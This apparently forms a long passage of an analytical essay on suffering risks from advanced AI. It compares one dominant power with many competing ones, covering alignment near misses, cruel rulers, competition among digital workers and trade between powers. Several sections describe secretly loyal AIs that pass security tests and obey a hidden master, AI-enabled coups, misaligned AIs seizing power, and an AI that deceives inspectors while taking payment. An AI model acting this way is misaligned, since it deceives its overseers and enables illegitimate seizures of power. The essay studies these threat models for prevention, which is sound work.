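If a near miss is no worse than indifference, all progress helps. If a near miss is *N* times as bad, with *N* above 1, progress at first increases the expected suffering, which falls below its starting level only once *a* is above 1 − 1/*N*. This threshold is 80% if *N* is 5, and 99.9% if *N* is 1,000.

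One reply is that developers should keep working on alignment until near misses become rare. Companies already have commercial reasons to make their AIs do what customers want, so stopping at *a* = 0 isn't realistic. Researchers could also focus on ensuring that an AI that cares about sentient beings is right about what is good for them. If there is a 50% chance that it cares, raising the chance that it is then right from 50% to 90% cuts the probability of a near miss from 25% to 5%, without changing the probability of indifference.

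DiGiovanni still doubts that alignment research reliably reduces s-risks, partly because an AI that shares human values might spread sentient life without preventing serious suffering in it. The Center on Long-Term Risk is developing tools to judge whether measures against s-risks, including its own, could make things worse.

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) recommended keeping AI designs far from any design that would lead to something worse than extinction. One way to do this is never to give an AI a complete description of human values. If its goal contains no information about which outcomes people would find worse than death, reversing the goal's sign can't make the AI pursue those outcomes. But an AI with such a limited goal couldn't build a utopia. Keeping this information out of today's language models altogether would also be difficult, because they learn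 from human writing, which describes many of the things people fear most. Developers might still be able to keep it out of a model's goals.

Sotala and Gloor suggest giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety tests. People with different values would have to agree on the tests, and the fallback would have to take over at the right time. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, rival AIs could threaten to cause suffering in order to control the AI. This safeguard therefore works better in a unipolar outcome, where no nearby rivals could make such threats.

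### One mistake everywhere

In a unipolar outcome, a single mistake could affect everything within reach. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of being a near miss. If one AI controls all resources, there is a 10% chance that a near miss controls everything. If ten AIs control a tenth each and their mistakes are independent, near misses still control 10% of resources on average. But there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is a near miss, and a tenth of the reachable universe is more than enough for an s-risk. Dividing power therefore makes the largest disasters less likely but makes some s-risk more likely. If similar training leads all ten AIs to make the same mistake, dividing power makes little difference.

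A single dominant AI would also have no other agents around to stop it or offer it something in exchange for changing its behaviour. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk raises the possibility that the mistake might not last for ever, because the AI's goals could drift as it spread to galaxies too far apart to communicate quickly.

A single power could also prevent others from creating happiness. Sotala and Gloor discuss Carl Shulman's argument that even a weak general preference for creating happiness over suffering could lead to more happiness than suffering overall. An uncaring singleton could stop anyone from acting on that preference. The loss of happiness matters to people who think happiness can outweigh suffering, but extra happiness elsewhere would not reduce the amount of suffering.

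An AI without rivals can spend resources on preventing suffering without a competitor getting ahead, and nobody can use its concern against it. If it would give up 0.1% of its resources to prevent all suffering among its workers, it will use workers that don't suffer when they require an extra 0.05%. An AI with no concern for suffering would use workers that suffer to save even a billionth of its resources. A change from no concern to slight concern could therefore prevent more suffering than a change from slight to strong concern.

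A singleton's concern for others would probably have to come from training. Sotala and Gloor note that the evolutionary reasons for human empathy may not apply to a singleton, which doesn't need anyone's cooperation.

An AI's aversion to suffering would also have to outweigh its other aims. A classical utilitarian AI would prefer its workers not to suffer, but by one estimate that Sotala and Gloor cite, each second of delay in settling space means the loss of 10¹⁴ potential lives. Spending a day designing workers that don't suffer would then mean losing about 9 × 10¹⁸ potential lives, so the AI might send out workers that suffer rather than wait. A modest aim of not causing suffering may be safer than an urgent aim of creating as much happiness as possible.

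### An aligned singleton as a remedy

A single AI with good values could prevent suffering that several independent powers might allow. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligent singleton could prevent almost any bad outcome, including suffering among workers and simulated minds. They think a world government is unlikely to form soon enough to do this instead. In a divided world, a power can prevent suffering in its own territory but may be unable to do so elsewhere. Each power might also leave it to the others to help any wild animals suffering on other planets.

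A divided world could sometimes prevent this suffering. If every power cared about it, each could prevent it in its own territory, and a power that didn't care might accept payment to stop causing it. A singleton would make the biggest difference when some power wanted to cause suffering and refused to bargain.

But a singleton that only follows its makers' instructions might not use its power in this way. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the makers tell the AI to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million used theirs for cruelty, that would be about 8,000 planets or galaxies.

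The makers' own values could also be a problem. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026) warn that aligning AI with society's present values could make today's moral blind spots permanent. An AI with those values might care as little about its own worker programs as most people do about farm animals. A contributor to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, argues that past societies failed to recognise their own atrocities and that moral errors do more damage as power grows.

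Sotala and Gloor report a more hopeful view from Ben West, who thinks people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People keep animals in factory farms because this produces meat efficiently, so a cheaper alternative could end the practice. A superintelligent AI might find cheap alternatives to many harmful practices. But West acknowledges that efficiency could also lead to suffering, for example in simulated games full of sentient characters.

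Sotala and Gloor also suggest assigning an AI the task of giving people more time to work out carefully what its final goals should be. A singleton could put off settling space in the meantime, without the risk that a rival on Earth would settle it first.

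## One ruler who controls the AI

An AI can understand its instructions perfectly and still cause astronomical suffering if the person giving them is cruel. Dictators have always needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay for it all. These people could refuse, stall or change sides, which limited what a dictator could do. If AI did their jobs, a ruler would no longer need their consent.

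### Seizing power without helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. A coup normally needs many helpers, any of whom may expose it. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 3% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. But 100 copies of one AI model would probably all make the same choice, so if the model has a 3% chance of refusing, the plotters have a 97% chance of getting its help.

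The report identifies three risk factors:

- Leaders could replace human staff with AIs that are loyal only to them.
- Developers could give AIs secret loyalties. Such an AI would pass security tests and seem to serve its customers or its country, but obey its hidden master when the time came. If it helped build later AIs, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AIs that are far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading people or breaking into computers.

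How someone could use AI to seize power depends on the position they already hold. A president could fill the army and civil service with AIs that obey the president personally, and then ignore the courts and the next election. A general with automated troops could stage a military coup without persuading any other officers. The head of an AI company has no troops, but could make the AI systems that the army buys secretly loyal to them, or use exclusive access to the company's AI to design weapons and build them privately. An elected leader could also use AI to weaken the press, the courts and the opposition gradually, in which case there may be no single day on which the coup happens.

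Exclusive access requires a lead over everyone outside the group. In 2026, staff at leading companies used new models for weeks before the public could, but rival companies were usually close behind. If the leading projects merged under one government, those rivals would be gone, and whoever controlled the merged project would have the best AI to themselves.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who attempt such a coup have to trust their AIs to use force and can't easily use other people to keep the AIs in check. Misaligned AIs could then take power for themselves. Some attempts at one-person rule would therefore end with an AI in charge instead of the would-be dictator.

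### Why the rule might never end

Protest movements have brought down many governments, but apparently not the most totalitarian ones. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) notes that Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, that foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and that North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948. The deaths of Stalin and Mao made a large difference, because their successors kept their parties in power but killed far fewer people.

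AI might prevent all of these endings. It could watch every citizen all the time, which no secret police has had the staff to do. The ruler might not die if medicine could extend life indefinitely or if a computer could run a working copy of the ruler's brain, though neither technology exists. Even without them, a dying ruler could order loyal AIs to keep enforcing the same policies, which would only require that the AIs keep their goals. In a unipolar outcome, there would be no foreign army that could invade.

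If other powers existed, they might still leave the regime alone. North Korea's economy is tiny, but it can threaten enough damage to discourage an invasion. States also value sovereignty, dislike distant wars and sometimes need a cruel regime as an ally, as the United States and Britain needed Stalin's. If the victims were digital minds, outsiders might doubt that they could suffer at all. Althaus and co-authors therefore think that fanatics could permanently hold a small part of a multipolar world, and that even 1% of the reachable universe would be enough for astronomical suffering.

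No regime has yet had such tools, so this is speculation about what AI might make possible. A ruler who lived for thousands of years might also become kinder or crueler.

### Do cruel people gain power more often?

Psychologists call four overlapping traits the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a tendency to manipulate people without moral scruples. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance with a need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt, and sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) calls people malevolent if they clearly have high levels of at least some of these traits. It suggests that such people may be over-represented among political, military and business leaders, because they want power more than others do and are better at getting it.

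A small advantage can compound over a career. Suppose 2% of the people who enter politics are cruel, and that they are twice as likely as others to succeed at each of three stages on the way to the top. They are then eight times as likely as others to reach the top, and about 14% of those who reach it are cruel.

As evidence, Althaus and Baumann cite psychological studies of managers, officers and American presidents. They also list dictators, including Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein, whose biographies describe extreme vanity, betrayal of friends or enjoyment of cruelty.

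The list of dictators is weak evidence about leaders in general. As Althaus and Baumann acknowledge, historians look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and may overlook the same traits in leaders who did good. The causes are also hard to separate, because political collapse and extreme ideologies lead to atrocities and also help ruthless people rise. Power may make people worse, in which case a kind candidate could become a cruel ruler and choosing leaders carefully would help less.

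Althaus and Baumann argue that personality matters, noting that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. This is suggestive, but the two later leaders also governed a richer and more settled country than the one Stalin took over.

The studies are also limited as evidence about s-risks because the traits most closely tied to seeking power are Machiavellianism and narcissism, while the most worrying trait in a ruler with unlimited power is sadism. A vain and manipulative ruler might want admiration and obedience without wanting anyone to suffer. The four traits tend to occur together, so selection for one probably raises the others, but by less.

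Malevolent people can also be hard to recognise. Researchers often study psychopaths in prisons, where they find those who were too impulsive to avoid getting caught. A malevolent person with good self-control may never see a therapist or a judge. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements, though some such expressions of trust may have been diplomacy.

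### Rulers who punish out of conviction

A ruler who takes no pleasure in suffering may still think that some people deserve it. Althaus and co-authors define ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. In an earlier note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus warned that fanatics may consider it morally good to make wrongdoers suffer, and may count everyone who rejects their ideology as a wrongdoer.

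This could make a fanatic more dangerous than a sadist. A sadist might be satisfied with a limited number of victims, while a fanatic who felt a duty to punish all the guilty would have more people to punish as the population grew. Many fanatics will also sacrifice their own comfort and safety for the cause, so they would be harder to buy off.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatical actors and less than 3% to democracies. Althaus and co-authors classified the events themselves and say they are unsure about many of the classifications. They counted only intentional killing, which excludes accidental famines, and deaths are a poor measure of suffering.

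Their survey is more direct evidence about the wish to punish. They asked people in six countries whether humanity should create a hell to punish evil people forever if none existed. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed, separately chose "forever" as the right length of punishment, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did. Agreement was somewhat more common among people who scored higher on sadism or fanaticism.

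The percentages describe only the 1,084 respondents who met the study's criteria, about a third of the 3,082 who took part. The study used online samples, the questions were abstract, and many people gave inconsistent answers. The survey makes it harder to assume that almost nobody would want such punishment, but it can't show how many people would carry it out, because endorsing it in a survey is very different from ordering it.

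A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objected to its focus on fanatics. The commenter pointed to the Indonesian massacres of 1965 and 1966, which killed between 500,000 and a million people and which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence, and concluded that ideologies which present themselves as rational and benevolent can also lead to mass violence. A test for fanaticism might therefore miss a dangerous ruler who was sure of acting for everyone's good.

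Fanatics also have disadvantages. Althaus and co-authors find that fanatical ideologies clearly govern only three authoritarian states, which together produce about 0.5% of the world's output. Dogma leads to bad decisions, and fanatics of different kinds usually hate each other.

But most fanatics who came to power did so through a coup or revolution, so easier coups could help them. AI might help unpopular opportunists even more. Fanatics have always had an advantage in finding followers who would kill and die for them, and AI would let someone without any followers attempt a coup.

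### One ruler or ten

Suppose each ruler has a 2% chance of being cruel. With one ruler, there is a 2% chance that a cruel person controls everything. With ten independent rulers who each control a tenth of the world, the chance that at least one is cruel is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. As with near misses, dividing power doesn't change the expected share of the world under cruel rulers, which is 2% in both cases.

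The 2% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance were 11%, the lowest national figure for the survey question about creating a hell, the probability that at least one of the ten is cruel would be about 69%.

Even with equal shares, the amount of suffering can differ. If a cruel ruler uses a fixed fraction of the resources they control to harm people, one ruler and ten are equally bad on average. But if the ruler wants to punish a limited number of enemies and a tenth of the world's resources is enough, ten rulers are ten times as bad on average, because there are ten chances of getting a cruel one. Ten rulers would then be less bad than one only if more than nine tenths of a cruel ruler's enemies lived in the other territories, where the ruler couldn't reach them.

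The other nine rulers could also take in refugees, impose sanctions, pay the cruel ruler to stop, or invade. If they prevented half of the suffering the cruel ruler would otherwise cause, dividing power would halve the expected total. But if they care about suffering, the cruel ruler could threaten to cause more, as an uncaring AI could threaten a caring one. Dividing power then reduces suffering only if the other rulers prevent more suffering than the threats add.

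How a sole ruler wins power could matter more than any of this. Suppose the ten rulers come first and one of them later conquers the rest. If cruel rulers are no better at conquest than others, the winner has a 2% chance of being cruel. If a cruel ruler always wins when there is one, perhaps because nobody else is willing to start the war, the chance rises to 18%. Choosing the sole ruler by lottery would also give a 2% chance. Althaus and Baumann similarly argue that in ordinary politics, hereditary monarchs and people chosen at random are as likely to be malevolent as the general population, while fierce competition may favour the most ruthless.

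The chance that a permanent office eventually goes to a cruel person can become very large. If one mortal ruler follows another and each has an independent 2% chance of being cruel, the chance that at least one of the first 35 is cruel is just over 50%. Most cruel rulers would do limited damage if they died and a better ruler followed. But if any ruler could use AI to rule for ever, the first cruel one might never be replaced. Rules that stop a ruler from abolishing the succession would therefore matter as much as the choice of the first ruler.

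### A single authority bound by law

A unipolar outcome doesn't require a dictator. Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, and an AI could obey a constitution or a council instead of one person. Suppose the same ten people jointly govern the whole world and need six votes to give the AI any order. If each independently has a 2% chance of being cruel, the chance that six or more are cruel is about 1 in 80 million. Sharing one authority could therefore be much safer than dividing the world into ten territories, where a single cruel ruler could act without the others' approval.

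But council members who rose through the same party or share an ideology are not independent. One member may also take over the council, as Stalin took over the Soviet Union's collective leadership. The arrangement is safe only if the AI refuses orders from anyone who tries to bypass the vote.

*AI-enabled coups* recommends that companies set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power, test their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their most capable systems with several independent parties. It also recommends that governments set clear principles limiting their own use of AI and oversee the leading projects. Copies of a model tend to behave alike, which can help plotters, but if developers succeeded in training the model to refuse to help with coups, every copy would refuse.

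An AI that obeys the law would not be enough to stop a would-be dictator, who may first change the law. After a failed coup, Hitler destroyed German democracy from within, using both legal office and terror. The AI would have to protect certain limits on power even against the government in office. That could make it harder for a legitimate government to correct an AI that had misunderstood those limits.

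Althaus and Baumann propose screening people before they get such power, including anyone whose judgements guide the training of an advanced AI. Existing questionnaires are easy to cheat, so they want research into tests that people can't manipulate, perhaps based on brain activity. If 20 out of 1,000 candidates are cruel, and a test catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others, it flags 18 cruel candidates and 49 harmless ones. The proportion of cruel people falls from 2% of all candidates to about 0.2% of those who pass, but nearly three quarters of those who fail are harmless. A government could also misuse the test to exclude its opponents, and the test might miss the most skilful deceivers.

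Althaus and co-authors also propose better information security and controls on computing power, to keep fanatics and malevolent people from getting advanced AI. These measures partly conflict with sharing access more widely. Restricting access lowers the chance that a user is cruel, but it also leaves fewer people able to stop one who is.

The same trade-off applies to the coup report's advice that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. If each of three suppliers has an independent 5% chance of building a hidden loyalty into its product, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. If one disloyal system can take over alone, using three suppliers makes a coup more likely than using one. If a coup requires at least two disloyal systems, the chance of having that many is about 0.7%. To get this benefit, governments would have to design the systems so that any two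 could stop the third.

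## Many AIs in open competition

Powers that don't fight or threaten each other can still compete for energy, materials and customers. If the cheapest way to get work done involves minds that suffer, every power has a reason to use it, and one that refuses may fall behind. Factory farming spread in much the same way, because farmers who gave their animals better lives had higher costs.

### From cheap copies to subsistence

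In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) explains how competition between minds could destroy most of what people value. His main example is the upload, a working copy of a human brain that runs on a computer, but the argument also applies to AIs.

Average income has risen for two centuries because output has grown faster than population. Bostrom thinks this is temporary. Two things limit population growth: most people want fewer children than they could support, and children take many years to grow up. An upload that wanted as many copies of itself as possible would face neither limit, since each copy could start work at once. If its numbers doubled every week, it would have more copies after 33 weeks than there are people today.

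Output could not grow as fast as the number of copies. If output doubled every four weeks and the number of copies doubled every week, then after 12 weeks output would be 8 times as large, but there would be 4,096 times as many copies, so income per copy would have fallen to 1/512 of its original level. Making another copy would remain worthwhile until the copy earned only what it cost to run, which is the subsistence level. A welfare programme that guaranteed every copy a higher income would go bankrupt. Even expanding into space at the speed of light would help only briefly, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of time, while unchecked copying grows exponentially.

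Most uploads might prefer to make few copies of themselves, but those that wanted many would soon outnumber them. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes all birth control and has grown quickly because its women have nine children on average.

Selection then affects how the copies live. Suppose two types of worker start out equally common, but one spends a tenth of its time on friends, games and music. Its numbers therefore grow 10% more slowly. By the time the other type has doubled 100 times, the sociable type has doubled 90 times and makes up 0.1% of the population.

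Dancing, parties and sport have survived among humans partly because they show off health and wealth, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom can't rule out that future minds will need similar displays, but he is sceptical, because minds that could inspect each other's code would have less reason to show off.

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares human workers in such an economy to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and only 2 million by the early 1950s, because machines did their work more cheaply. People who own capital could still live well, but those who depend on wages might not earn enough to survive.

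### Poverty without pain

Neither of Bostrom's two scenarios for this kind of future has to involve suffering, though both are often cited as examples of mass suffering. In "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads buy arithmetic, language and even personal decisions from specialised modules, until no complete conscious mind is left. The economy is enormously rich, but nobody exists to enjoy it or to suffer. In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may still be conscious, but they do nothing except repetitive drudgery. Bostrom calls this world radically impoverished, which does not imply that its workers are in pain.

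A digital worker subsists on hardware and electricity, and if it can't pay for them, it stops running without going hungry. Competition therefore leads to mass suffering only if the workers are sentient and their suffering either makes them more productive or costs more to remove than to leave in.

Biology offers some evidence both for and against the idea that competition leads to suffering. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) notes that natural selection often supports welfare indirectly, since an animal in severe distress is less likely to survive and reproduce. But selection also produced pain, and many species have far more young than can survive.

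Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gives the most favourable account of an economy of uploads. He also expects wages to fall close to subsistence. But employers would mostly copy a small number of exceptionally productive people, and he expects those people to like their work. Their copies would never be ill or hungry, and pleasant virtual surroundings would cost very little. Most people in history were poor by modern standards, and Hanson doesn't think this made their lives worthless.

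His account is most convincing for work that needs judgement and enthusiasm, and less so for simple tasks that a stripped-down mind could do or for AIs that never had a human personality. An economy of mostly happy workers could also contain a great deal of suffering. If there were 10¹⁵ workers and one in a thousand was miserable, the miserable workers would outnumber all the people who have ever lived by about ten to one.

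### How people could lose their influence

Competition could also sideline the people who might object to such suffering. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

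If AI could replace people in all these roles, a company that kept humans in charge would lose business to one that didn't, and a state that relied on human officials would fall behind its rivals. This could happen even if each AI followed its instructions and nobody planned a takeover. In a simplified model from *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete.

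The obvious remedy is to tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but this would make people more dependent on the state. Governments that rely on oil revenue already have less reason to listen to their citizens than governments that rely on taxing them. A government that relied on AI profits might have even less reason to listen, and it could also stop people's payments.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while losing control of the economy. If output grew a thousandfold and people's share fell from 100% to 1%, they would be ten times as rich as before. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from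 lost jobs to unmet basic needs and classes it as a danger that many agents create together without intending to.

Even absolute disempowerment would not be an s-risk by itself, because the number of people alive is tiny on a cosmic scale. It matters for s-risks mainly because it could remove potential protectors. Voters and customers can demand better treatment for farm animals, but people who had lost that influence could do little for digital minds. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them. An ideology spread by AIs could survive however much it harmed people.

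*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause would give people time to secure legal claims to income and political power while others still needed their labour.

### The cost of keeping one's values

Christiano and Shulman doubt that competition must erode good values. They think it favours powers that are patient and good at acquiring resources, and that a power with almost any final goal can be both. An altruistic power could expand as fast as its rivals, then use its resources to help others once nothing was left to claim.

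It could also afford some spending on welfare along the way. Suppose two powers start out equal, and one accepts a slightly lower growth rate so that it can treat its workers well. The table shows how large it is compared with its rival after the rival has grown by various amounts:

| Reduction in growth rate | Rival grows a million-fold | Rival grows a trillion-fold | Rival grows 10³⁰-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
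| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| 1% | 87% | 76% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% | 6% | 0.1% |

A power that grows 1% more slowly than its rivals remains a serious competitor even after an enormous expansion, while one that grows 10% more slowly becomes insignificant. This assumes that a faster-growing neighbour doesn't use its advantage to take the slower power's territory.

A power that wants to create happiness can wait until the expansion is over. Waiting works less well for a power that wants to prevent suffering, because it can't undo what workers suffer during the expansion. To prevent that suffering, it has to use painless workers while it is still competing, so it matters a great deal whether this slows its growth by 0.1% or by 10%.

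Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) agrees that patient people who save and invest will tend to control more of the future, but points out that they may be selfish or follow a misguided ideology. For example, someone could want more galaxies simply to own them. Great wealth doesn't seem to have made people very generous so far. Forethought estimates that billionaires could spend about $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they give away only about $50 billion.

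### Property and treaties

If competition wears away what people value, laws could restrain it. Bostrom suggests taxing minds that have cut out everything except work and using the money to subsidise those that still have friendships, play and other things worth living for. He gives three reasons why secure property and a free market might not be enough to protect the second group:

- Powerful competitors could steal from them, either by force or by lobbying for unfair laws.
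- Their own values, or those of their descendants, could change over time.
- Many people might want such minds to survive, but each could leave the expense to others.

A single country that adopted this policy would grow more slowly than its rivals. If it expected them to overtake it, it might drop the policy long before they did. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control the process. He doesn't claim that the bleak scenarios are the most likely outcome without a singleton.

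The singleton could be an alliance. If its members could enforce a treaty strongly enough to stop harmful competition, the outcome might therefore be unipolar, even if they governed themselves in all other matters.

Powers could also do without a common enforcer if defence were much easier than attack, because even a slow-growing power could then keep its territory. Bostrom notes that strict property rights might limit the slower powers' losses to resources they didn't already own. Those would still be nearly all resources, since almost all of space is unclaimed.

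### Paying others to prevent suffering

Powers with different values can also trade. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two equally strong groups competing to control the first human-level AI. One wants to preserve wild nature as it is, and the other wants to end wild animal suffering. If the winner gets everything, which it values at 100, and the loser gets nothing, each group's expected value is 50.

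In a compromise, the two groups remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the first group cares about least, such as insects that larger animals don't need. Tomasik supposes that each group values this result at 60. In Fearon's model of war, both sides gain from a deal because they avoid the damage of fighting. In Tomasik's example, both groups would gain even if fighting did no damage, because they care about different things.

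*Moral Trade* gives the example of Victoria, who cares most about animals, and Paul, who cares most about poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives several hundred dollars a year to fight poverty. Both think the trade makes the world better, though neither has changed the other's mind.

In the same way, AIs that care about suffering could pay others to use workers that don't suffer. Suppose the caring AIs control 5% of all resources, and switching would cost the other AIs 2% of theirs. Full compensation would take 1.9% of all resources, leaving the caring AIs with 3.1%. If switching cost the others 10%, the caring AIs could cover a little over half of it by spending everything they had.

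A minority can't do this under a single indifferent AI, because it has nothing left to offer. If the same two groups fought for total control and their chances matched their shares of the resources, the indifferent side would have a 95% chance of winning, and it would then use suffering workers wherever they were cheaper. Tomasik therefore wants rivals to agree on a compromise before anyone wins. He also thinks they should do so before they settle space, because a congress for our supercluster of galaxies would take up to 55 million years to assemble, and its decisions would take just as long to reach the most distant members.

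Such bargains have several weaknesses. Their terms depend on the parties' power, so suffering minds get nothing unless someone powerful cares about them. People often refuse to trade away something they consider sacred, and Tomasik reports that offers of money can make them less willing. A minority that pays compensation every year may also shrink as its rivals grow, so it would do better to give up some territory once in exchange for a permanent promise, which someone would then have to enforce. An indifferent AI might also use suffering workers just to get paid for stopping, which would turn trade into coercion.

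### Technology for a decentralised world

The 2025 essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, written at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, argues that people have given too little thought to how a world of many powers could go well. It acknowledges the dangers of such a world, including takeover attempts, widespread access to dangerous technology and harmful competition. But it argues that a single organisation in control of advanced AI might stop innovating, miss deception by its own AIs because too few outsiders tested them, and fail everywhere at once. The essay doesn't claim that a multipolar outcome is necessarily better or more likely.

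Part of its argument is about computer security. An operating system's kernel controls what programs can do, and researchers have proved mathematically that a small one called seL4 keeps programs isolated from each other. Each program gets access only to what it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one can't easily reach the rest. Building autonomous vehicles and other systems in a similar way could make AIs harder to attack, which would help slower-growing powers keep what they have.

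The essay also proposes AI representatives that look for mutually beneficial deals, negotiate the terms and make the deals easier to enforce. If these agents could read each other's code, they could verify that others would keep bargains to prevent suffering, but threats would also become more believable.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process data without being able to read it, could make those bargains harder to enforce. It is still too slow for large AI systems, but if it became practical, an inspector might be unable to tell whether an encrypted program contained suffering minds. A power could then accept payment for using painless workers and secretly keep using workers that suffer.

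The essay's most speculative proposal is to develop brain emulations, or uploads, as a counterweight to a single dominant AI. Bostrom's argument also concerns emulations, which, unlike most AIs, would be copies of beings we know can suffer. The essay mentions this danger but leaves open whether competition between emulations would drive them down to subsistence.

### When competition is worse than one ruler

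Whether competition leads to more suffering than a single ruler depends largely on whether powers that care about suffering lose ground to their rivals or can pay them to change. Suppose workers suffer unless someone pays for a painless design, which costs 2% of the resources they work with. Each ruler has an independent 30% chance of caring, and one who cares will spend up to a fifth of their resources on preventing suffering. With these invented figures, the average share of the world's resources that suffering workers manage is:

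| Arrangement | Share managed by suffering workers |
|---|---|
| One ruler | 70% |
| Ten equal powers with secure borders and no trade | 70% |
| Ten powers in unlimited competition, no trade | Rises from 70% towards 100% |
| Ten equal powers that can make binding deals | 3% |

In the last case, a single power that cares can get painless workers used everywhere by trading away 2% of the world's resources, which is a fifth of its own one-tenth share. Suffering then continues only if none of the ten powers cares. If their values are independent, the probability of this is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If their values were perfectly correlated, there would be a 70% chance that none of them cared, and trade would not help.

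Unlimited competition is therefore worse than one ruler if workers who suffer cost less than painless ones, the powers can't make or verify binding deals, and a sole ruler has some chance of caring about suffering. A large cost difference makes this more likely, since powers that care then shrink faster and can buy less. If painless workers are just as efficient, a power can choose them without falling behind.

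Competition can also discourage cruelty, because cruelty uses up resources. A power that devotes a tenth of its output to harming its enemies will fall behind, just as it would if it devoted that tenth to music, unless its cruelty helps it win concessions. A sole ruler has no competitors to fall behind. Rules that shelter kind powers from competition, such as secure borders, would protect cruel rulers too.

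Suppose a sole ruler has a 30% chance of being caring, a 68% chance of being indifferent and a 2% chance of being cruel. If a caring ruler causes no suffering, an indifferent one causes 1 unit and a cruel one causes *k* units, a sole ruler causes 0.68 + 0.02*k* units on average. Unlimited competition causes at most about 1 unit in the long run if it eliminates the cruel powers along with the caring ones, so it is then worse than a sole ruler only if *k* is below 16. If *k* is 100, a sole ruler causes about 2.7 units on average, and even unlimited competition is better.

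## Combining the cases into one estimate

A single dominant power would end conflict and competition within its reach, but nobody could restrain it if its ruler were cruel or its AI had the wrong goals. Whether such a power would lower the risk of astronomical suffering depends on how dangerous each of these routes to suffering is and how likely each kind of outcome is.

### Four routes side by side

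| Route | Cause of the suffering | Possible scale | Dependence on polarity | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between AIs | An AI carries out a threat after bargaining fails | Very large even with few resources, because the AI threatens whatever its target most wants to prevent | Needs at least two powers, though a sole survivor on Earth might meet rivals from elsewhere | Surrogate goals, compatible bargaining rules, training that doesn't reward spite |
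| One AI with wrong goals | Workers or simulated minds suffer as a by-product, or the AI is mistaken about what is good for sentient beings | From a tiny share of the AI's resources to all of them | Possible in any outcome, but a sole AI repeats its mistake everywhere | Safer goal designs, fallback goals, a modest aversion to causing suffering |
| One cruel ruler | The ruler enjoys suffering or wants to punish people | From a limited number of enemies to everyone under the ruler's control | Permanent rule is easier without rivals, but a cruel ruler could also hold part of a divided world | Shared control of AI, AIs that refuse to help with coups, screening of leaders |
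| Open competition | Workers that suffer cost less than workers that don't | Up to most of the economy | Needs several powers that can't enforce an agreement | Binding deals, secure borders, cheaper painless workers |

A unipolar outcome can rule out only two of these routes to astronomical suffering, conflict and open competition. A multipolar outcome rules out none, but it limits how much of the world one mistaken AI or cruel ruler can control.

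Reducing the risk from one route can increase the risk from another. For example, DiGiovanni points out that progress in alignment could give malevolent people reliable control of a powerful technology.

Remedies also differ in how many people already have a reason to pursue them. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* separates conditions that mainly raise s-risks from those that also raise other risks, such as extinction. Careless racing between developers plausibly raises both s-risks and the risk of extinction, so anyone worried about extinction has a reason to oppose it. Far fewer people have a reason to study what happens when an AI's threat fails.

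The table leaves out natural s-risks, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets. DiGiovanni suggests that a future civilisation might not help these animals because it might not care about them, might have other priorities, or might fear making things worse. Settling space would let it help them, but would also let it cause much more suffering itself. One power could neglect wild animals as easily as several could, so polarity probably matters less for natural s-risks than for the four routes above.

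### The basic formula

The total probability of an s-risk is an average of the two conditional risks, weighted by the odds of each outcome:

total risk = P(unipolar) × risk if unipolar + P(multipolar) × risk if multipolar.

To use invented numbers, if the two outcomes are equally likely and the risk of astronomical suffering is 1% given a unipolar outcome and 3% given a multipolar one, the total risk is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 3% = 2%.

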